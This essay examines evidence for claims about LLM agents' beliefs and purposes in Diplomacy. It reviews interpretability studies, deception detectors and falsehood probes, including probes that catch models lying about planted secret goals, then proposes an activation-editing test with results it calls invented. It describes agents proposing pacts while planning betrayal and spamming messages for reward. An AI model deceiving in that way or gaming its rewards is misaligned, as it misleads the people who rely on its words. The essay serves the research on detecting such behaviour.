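*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used features to study how an agent changed as it learned Diplomacy. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning in Duffy and colleagues' software. The agent gained or lost 1 point for each supply centre it gained or lost. It also earned a small bonus for holding more centres than it started with, and 0.02 points for each message it sent in a movement phase. The researchers collected 6,400 game records from two training runs. The agent improved in only one of them, and most of the analysis used 900 records from that run.

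The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 27B read the records and used a published sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's activations into about 262,000 possible features. They did not measure Qwen's own activations. They checked whether each feature became more or less active on the agent's text as training went on. A language model then labelled the promising features and grouped similar ones into hypotheses, such as that the agent increasingly adopts Napoleon's manner.

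These features describe Qwen's text as Gemma processes it. If a feature for scheming became more active, that would show that Qwen's writing had come to resemble text about scheming, which a careful human reader might also notice, but not that anything inside Qwen represented a scheme. The study therefore provides black-box evidence about the negotiating agent, even though its tools come from white-box research. Yan and colleagues present it as a way to study behaviour without analysing the trained model directly.

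For comparison, they also had language models summarise the games and propose hypotheses. They then tested hypotheses from all three sources. Three language-model judges each saw two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later. A hypothesis passed if reading it made the judges significantly more accurate. Three developers of the training environment also rated how helpful the hypotheses seemed, from 0 to 1.

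| Source of the hypotheses | Passed the judges' test | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 |
| Summaries by language models | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 |

The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers chose the extracts. If a behaviour was expected to increase, they took the late extract from passages that showed it and the early one at random. A judge who had read the Napoleon hypothesis could correctly identify the late extract by its imperial titles, even if such titles had been just as common early on. But when Yan and colleagues drew both extracts at random, the average gain from features fell only from 8 percentage points to 7.

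People found the hypotheses much harder to use than the judges did. In a second study, 32 volunteers did the judges' task and were right about 48 per cent of the time without help. Eight of the 18 hypotheses made them more accurate and ten made them less accurate. A hypothesis about dividing the map into "my" and "your" territory raised their accuracy by 52 points. One about switching to foreign languages, which had helped the judges, lowered it by 28 points, partly because several pairs of extracts contained no foreign language. Each of these figures is uncertain because the 277 responses were spread over 18 hypotheses. The study also seems to have used the same overall baseline to calculate every change in accuracy, so some of the differences between hypotheses may come from how hard the extracts were.

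The hypothesis closest to the purpose claim was that the agent increasingly proposed pacts while secretly planning aggression against the same powers. It came from the summaries, not from a feature. It raised the judges' accuracy by 26.7 points, but the p-value was 0.653, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 65 per cent of the time. With 50 pairs and three judges, a gain that large should give a p-value of about 0.001 or less, so either the test used far fewer comparisons or one of the figures is wrong. Volunteers who read a similar hypothesis, about proposing peace just before attacking, became 23 points less accurate.

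This result is no evidence that the agent learned to make treacherous pacts. It also isn't good evidence that the agent didn't, because the extracts were only 250 tokens long, and passages that short will rarely contain both a pact and the plan to break it.

Some of the clearest findings had ordinary explanations. The features distinguished the successful run from the failed one three batches before the scores did, but only because the agent in the successful run had learned to use the command that ends a phase. Another feature tracked duplicate messages, which the agent sent to collect the reward for messaging. The agent also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned it nothing. The repetition in the diary was a side effect of the scoring, but a reader could have mistaken it for a sign of determination.

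Yan and colleagues also added ten of the learned behaviours to the prompt of an untrained Qwen playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, with a reported p-value of 0.006. They describe ten games with the new prompt and ten without, but that p-value is consistent with twenty of each, and ten of each would give about 0.05. Even if the gain is real, the test doesn't show which behaviours helped, because they added all ten together.

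### The shortage of confirmed deceptions

To measure how well a deception detector works inside a negotiating agent, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some goal. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher must already know the model's beliefs and goals, which the detector was supposed to help establish.

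Some behaviour misleads others without any such strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. One could test whether the dog is trying to influence its owner's beliefs by checking whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. France's reassurances could be a similar habit, and a detector that works on such habits may fail to detect planned deception.

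Role play also makes dishonesty harder to identify. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach under the White House, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, but surrounded the lie with descriptions of its posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was treating the prompt as a fiction exercise.

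A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, making its answer sincere. Likewise, if an experimenter falsely tells the model playing France in Diplomacy that Germany is about to attack, the model may sincerely warn England.

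Observers can usually guess an animal's motive, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does, but a language model's motives and beliefs are both uncertain.

Even with reliable labels, a detector may be unreliable, because deceptive acts may have no common cause inside the model. A chess program that searches through possible moves can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, without any component that represents them. An agent could also mislead its neighbours often without having a "deception" feature. Even if a feature always accompanies lies, it may be a by-product of something else, such as a more general process that tracks whether statements are true. Such a feature would be enough to detect lies, but not to show what made the agent lie.

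Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem. Researchers could take labels from a model's written reasoning, but the resulting detector might recognise only deception that the model puts into words. They could instead train a model to hold a known belief, but checking that the training had worked would raise the same difficulty.

They are more hopeful about three kinds of research. Researchers could run extra experiments on existing test cases to rule out role play and changes of belief. They could study complex tasks in which a model acts as well as talks, since an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence than a second statement. Researchers could also study when a model's beliefs persist from one context to another. Diplomacy suits the second kind of research better than a conversation does, because every letter is followed by orders, but role play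 remains a problem because the game involves playing a part.

### Looking for known falsehoods

One workaround that Smith and colleagues discuss is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Telling FIBS*. They count a model as believing something if its input contains clear evidence for it, if the model says so once they remove a pressure to lie, or if its training required it to learn the fact.

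Researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, including some from the *Among Us* software. In most of these, the transcript itself shows which statements are false. To test an answer, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores when the reply is "Yes" and when it is "No". The probes also did well at detecting agents that were secretly pursuing a side task.

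Their most relevant test for hidden aims used two models that had learned different secret goals. Both denied having a particular goal, and one of them was lying. The denials had the same structure, so a reader couldn't have told from the text which were false. The probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the true ones.

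This is much stronger evidence than the *Among Us* result, because the probe must have used something that isn't in the transcript. But it depends on whether the researchers successfully planted the goals, and a goal acquired in training may leave a clearer trace than a plan France forms mid-game.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive cases when its threshold allows few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use software tools under pressure. Its probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent. Like the Diplomacy features, this probe read activations from one model (GLM-4.7-Flash) as that model processed records from another (Gemini).

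Suppose a probe had the same rates for single messages in Diplomacy, and 5 per cent of the messages were lies, as in human games in which senders marked their own lies. Among 1,000 messages, the looser threshold would catch about 28 of the 50 lies and flag 19 honest messages. The stricter one would catch about 9 lies and flag about as many honest messages. At either threshold, one flagged message would be too little evidence to conclude that an agent had lied, but the looser threshold could help researchers compare large numbers of messages.

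If researchers read a reliable falsehood probe when France made its promise to England, it could help distinguish a promise that France already meant to break from one that it abandoned later, which the orders can't do. It would still not show that France lied in order to move the English fleet. It would also miss much of what agents do in these games. In the *Among Us* games of Milkowski and Weninger, the judge classed most deceptive remarks as equivocation. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude statements that are misleading but true, so their probes aren't designed to flag France's warning to Germany, however carefully France chose it for its effect.

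## What a claim to understand the agent's cognition has to show

Suppose an agent playing Turkey in Diplomacy offers to help Austria take Serbia, and a spectator says that Turkey knows Austria wants Serbia. Two researchers with complete records of Turkey's letters, orders and activations could still disagree about whether the spectator is right, because they might have different views of what it takes to know or want something. One may think the claim is true if it successfully predicts what the agent does, while the other thinks it also depends on how the agent produced its behaviour.

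### When prediction is all there is

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Diplomacy players routinely take the intentional stance toward each other.

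According to Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. It has a particular belief if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

Dennett argues that attributing beliefs to something must add to our power to predict what it does. Otherwise even a lectern would count as a believer, since it stays where it is just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. We already knew the lectern would stay put, so talk of its beliefs adds no predictive power. Many explanations of finished Diplomacy games fail for the same reason, because the commentator fits a secret plan to orders that everyone has already seen and so predicts nothing.

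Dennett thinks that talking about beliefs is more than a convenience because it picks out real patterns in behavior. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker orders 500 shares. If they don't notice that many other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, Turkey could word its offer to Austria in many ways, and an observer who expects Turkey to offer help with Serbia has found what those wordings have in common.

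When two interpretations predict a system's behavior equally well, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is right. He considered this problem negligible in practice for human beings, the most complex systems we interpret this way. An agent we observe only in one board game gives us much less behavior to interpret, so ties are more likely.

Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationist. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) apply them to language models. Besides appealing to behaviour, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of internal representation.

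Dennett could accept all four claims about Turkey on behaviour alone, as long as each improved the predictions. But his version of the information claim would be weaker than the one used here, which requires something inside the agent that stands for Austria's aim.

### Behaviour without thought

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without having any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

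Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list would contain, on his rough figures, 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a logically possible machine is enough to refute a behavioural *definition* of intelligence.

In Block's other example, which is easier to arrange, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He looks like a genius until we learn his method. A language-model agent might similarly have copied a clever letter from its training text. But Block holds that if a machine has general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, not its designers'. So it matters whether Turkey reproduced a familiar letter or worked out an offer from Austria's situation.

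Block could accept the prediction claim on behavioural evidence alone, because that claim is only about behaviour. His argument concerns intelligence in general, but it extends naturally to the other three claims. A vast table of letters could include the offer of Serbia without having any state that represents what Austria wants.

In practice, Block's and Dennett's views are closer than they seem. Since nobody can build a complete table of replies, an agent that plays well in unfamiliar positions must compute its replies in a more compact way. Dennett makes the related point that a simple thermostat's internal state is hardly *about* heat, because the same device could as easily control the water in a tank. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuels, it would be much harder to interpret its states as being about anything but heat.

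However, an agent that only forecasts Austria's orders, as Cicero's planner does, is also far more compact than a lookup table. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the agent playing Turkey represents Austria's aim separately from its forecast of Austria's orders.

### Standards for an internal representation

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that finding a concept inside a model is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model might also believe a statement, want it to be true or merely suppose it. "Austria" and "Serbia" could both be active in Turkey's network because Austria borders Serbia, or because Turkey wants to keep Austria out. The spectator claims more specifically that Turkey represents Austria as *wanting* Serbia.

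Researchers can test a claim to understand an agent's cognition without deciding whether language models have minds. Chalmers allows for a thin sense of goals and representations that applies even to a thermostat set to 70 degrees.

He explains that most theories of representation rely on information, use or both. One of Turkey's internal states carries information about Austria's aim if it varies with that aim, and it has the right use if it affects Turkey's later processing and behaviour as a representation of that aim should. Information alone is weak evidence because correlations are easy to find, and use alone often leaves several interpretations open.

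Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposed a third condition, that the state must be able to misrepresent. Suppose Austria wants Serbia but convinces Turkey that it wants Greece. A state that represents Turkey's belief about Austria's aim should then indicate Greece, and Turkey's letters should reflect the mistake. If the state still indicates Serbia, it is tracking something other than that belief.

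*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. This objection matters for a claim that an agent understands other people's wants in general, but a standard tied to Diplomacy is enough for a claim about Turkey's play in that game.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

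- Accuracy: what researchers read from the state should mostly be true where they expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: rewording a statement shouldn't change the answer, and beliefs about "A" and "not A" should fit together.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

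Accuracy alone can be misleading. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had identified true statements with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in the original data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) also found some evidence against a uniform direction for truth, which can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

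Goals are harder to study than beliefs because, as Chalmers points out, researchers lack independent information about a model's goals to train a probe on. They can assign Austria an aim but can't be sure what Turkey itself is pursuing, so the information claim is easier to test than the purpose claim.

### Swapping internal states

The theory of causal abstraction provides a way to test a simple account of a complicated network. The account might be that Austria's aim and the board position together determine what Turkey offers Austria. Researchers match "Austria's aim" to a set of activations. They save those activations from a game in which Austria wants Greece and insert them while Turkey plays a game in which Austria wants Serbia. If the account is right, Turkey should now offer help with Greece.

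*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that if the network and the simple account respond alike to such swaps, that is evidence that the account correctly describes the network's computation. The match is rarely perfect, so researchers measure the share of swaps that have the predicted effect, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

The relevant activations may form a pattern spread over many neurons. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with making a search for such patterns practical in large language models. A search over many patterns may find one that works by luck, so researchers should check the result on games the search didn't use.

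In a simpler example, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the position from its activations. As Chalmers describes, changing the pattern for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white tile led the network to make moves that suited the altered board.

Letters are harder to predict than Othello moves. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but the two will act differently. The predictions for Turkey therefore have to allow for both honesty and deception.

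### Testing whether Turkey knows what Austria wants

In this invented but legal position, Serbia and Greece are empty, and an Austrian army in Albania borders both. A Turkish army in Bulgaria could support Austria into either. Russia could contest Serbia from Rumania, and Italy could contest Greece with a fleet in the Ionian Sea, so Austria needs help whichever it chooses. The experimenters secretly tell Austria to want Serbia in half the games and Greece in the other half. Turkey can learn which one Austria wants only from Austria's letters and moves.

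The researchers first look for the representation by training a probe on Turkey's activations just before it writes. They also vary what Italy wants, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting any interest in Greece. Some games should give Austria no preference, because a probe that has to choose between Serbia and Greece will pick one even when Austria favors neither. Dennett illustrates the same problem with a waiter who asks "How many?" when a customer orders baked beans, though the customer has no number in mind.

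They then check that the probe tracks Austria's goal and not just its likely moves. Suppose Austria's only free army is in Budapest, which borders Serbia but not Greece. The army will probably enter Serbia next whether Austria wants Serbia or Greece, because Serbia is on the way to Greece. The probe should still distinguish the two goals. If the army starts in Galicia instead, it will probably go to Budapest first even if Austria wants Serbia, and the probe should still indicate Serbia.

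A forecast that looks several turns ahead could also pass these checks. The researchers therefore need games in which Italy has made Greece impossible to capture, but Austria's letters show that it still wants Greece. In those games, Turkey should no longer expect Austria to take Greece, but should still represent Greece as Austria's aim.

Let m_S be Turkey's average activations in games where Austria wants Serbia, m_G the average in matching games where Austria wants Greece, and d = m_G − m_S. The researchers then replay the Serbia games and edit Turkey's activations from h to h + d. In control replays, they instead add a different change r of the same size (‖r‖ = ‖d‖). Some of these control changes should be random, and others should come from real differences between games, such as what Russia wants, because the network is more likely to respond to those than to random changes.

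Before running the replays, they write down what should happen. Turkey should offer Austria help with Greece more often and with Serbia less often. In its letters to Italy, Turkey should treat Austria as a rival for Greece, whether it warns Italy or asks Italy to stay away. Turkey's letters to England and its description of the board shouldn't change, and it shouldn't start trying to take Greece for itself.

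The researchers should also ask Turkey both what Austria wants and who wants Greece. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But as Chalmers notes, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't lead a model edited this way to name the Eiffel Tower. The edit had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

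Here are some invented results, with 60 replays in each row:

| Condition | Offers Austria help with Serbia | Offers Austria help with Greece | Treats Austria as Italy's rival for Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42 | 6 | 8 |
| Edit to "Greece" | 9 | 39 | 33 |
| Other edits of equal size | 40 | 7 | 9 |

After the edit, Turkey makes the predicted offer to Austria in 65 per cent of replays, compared with 10 per cent without it. The change in the letters to Italy is especially informative, because Turkey would have no reason to warn Italy about a rival if the edit had only made Turkey more likely to mention Greece to Austria.

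The researchers should then repeat the test on new boards, with other centres and other players, such as a Russia that wants Sweden. Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The probe fails on new boards | The researchers haven't found a general representation, though Turkey may have one in another form. |
| The probe follows Austria's next move when its aim points elsewhere | They have found a forecast. |
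| The probe follows the aim, but the edit has no effect | Turkey carries the information but may not use it, or it may have another copy. |
| Other edits of equal size have the same effect | The letters changed because of general disruption. |
| Only the letters to Austria change | The edit may affect what Turkey discusses with Austria, without changing a wider model of Austria's aim. |
| Turkey tries to take Greece itself | The edit has changed Turkey's own goal or made Greece more attractive to everyone. |
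| The predicted changes occur on the original boards only | Turkey may use a pattern specific to those positions. |
| The predicted changes occur on new boards, and little else changes | Turkey models what other players want and uses this in its letters. |

### The evidence each claim requires

Even a completely successful edit would not settle the claim about the agent's purpose. If Turkey then told Italy about Austria's plans to take Greece, it might be doing so to help Italy, to start a war between Italy and Austria, or because players usually share such news.

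To show that Turkey was manipulating Italy, researchers would have to show that it chose the letter for its effect and hid that purpose. For the first part, they could run the earlier test of intention inside the model. They would edit the state that represents Italy's response so that Turkey expects Italy to ignore the warning, then check whether Turkey still sends it. To show deception, they would also need evidence that Turkey didn't believe what it wrote at the time.

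| Claim | Evidence needed | Common evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecasts made in advance that beat simpler ones based on the agent's habits | A goal that explains games already played |
| Information | An internal state that follows another player's wants when those wants and the likely moves differ | A probe with high accuracy on familiar positions |
| Use | Edits to that state that change letters as predicted, when equal edits elsewhere don't | Letters that happen to suit what the recipient wants |
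| Purpose | Letters that depend on their expected effect, plus disbelief for deception or concealment for manipulation | A broken promise, or a diary entry in a villain's voice |

### Cicero and language-model agents

Cicero's published planning rule settles the prediction claim, but its planner has no state that represents what Austria wants, so researchers cannot edit one. They could change an intent from supporting Austria into Serbia to supporting it into Greece, and the letter would usually change to match. This would confirm that Cicero's letters follow its plans, but not that they depend on what Austria wants. The dialogue model also takes Austria's letters as input and might represent Austria's aim when phrasing a reply, so the full test would be worth running on that model.

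Dennett could still say that Cicero wants points. But an observer who took the intentional stance and treated Cicero like an ordinary friend would expect loyalty to influence its moves, and would predict them less accurately than someone who knew its design.

Block's example of Jones applies to only part of Cicero. Cicero's excuse about not seeing a message in time probably imitates human players, but its planner calculates its orders.

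For language-model agents, Duffy and colleagues' replays can provide evidence for the prediction claim. The information and use claims remain unproven, because none of the studies of model internals described earlier both found a negotiating agent's representation of what another player wanted and changed the agent's letters by editing that representation.

The editing test is also harder with a long-running agent. If researchers edit the aim that the model playing Turkey attributes to Austria, the model may restore the original aim when it rereads a diary entry saying that Austria wants Serbia. The researchers would have to change the diary too, or apply the edit throughout the turn.

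### Are these standards stricter than the ones for people?

We say that people want things without examining their brains. For the prediction claim, the same behavioural evidence should count for a language model, without examining its internals. The comparison with people is less convincing for the other claims.

We know roughly how people come to say what they want, because we do it ourselves and share their biology and culture. We can also give them a reason to be honest. If someone has to choose between winning a dollar if Austria wants Serbia and winning a dollar if it wants Greece, their choice shows which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Training on human writing also makes a model likely to write humanlike letters, even if the process behind them is quite different from ours.

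Researchers have better access to a model's internals than to a person's, so it is reasonable to use that access. Still, the objection is a useful warning against demanding too much. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but process information differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent for that reason. Likewise, a Diplomacy agent doesn't have to represent Austria's wants as a person would. Herrmann and Levinstein also admit that their uniformity requirement is partly for the researcher's convenience. An agent that stores different players' wants in different ways could fail it and still know what those players want.

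### When prediction is enough

A player deciding whether to rely on Turkey mainly needs to know how likely it is to keep its word. If Turkey has kept 190 of 200 similar promises, that record may be all the player needs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust an AI system without examining its internals, for example if it gives reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. They also support efforts to build systems that don't deceive.

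The record is less useful when the situation changes. Suppose breaking any of those 200 promises would have gained Turkey at most one centre, but breaking the next one would win it the game. An agent that values keeping its word and one that has never had enough reason to break it could have identical records. More games may distinguish the two agents if researchers can safely vary the stakes. Otherwise, an internal test may help if it has worked in other cases where researchers could check the outcome.

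A researcher who accuses Turkey of manipulation needs more evidence than a correct forecast that Turkey will break its promise. Someone who only wants to decide whether to accept Turkey's offer doesn't have to settle whether Turkey is manipulating them.
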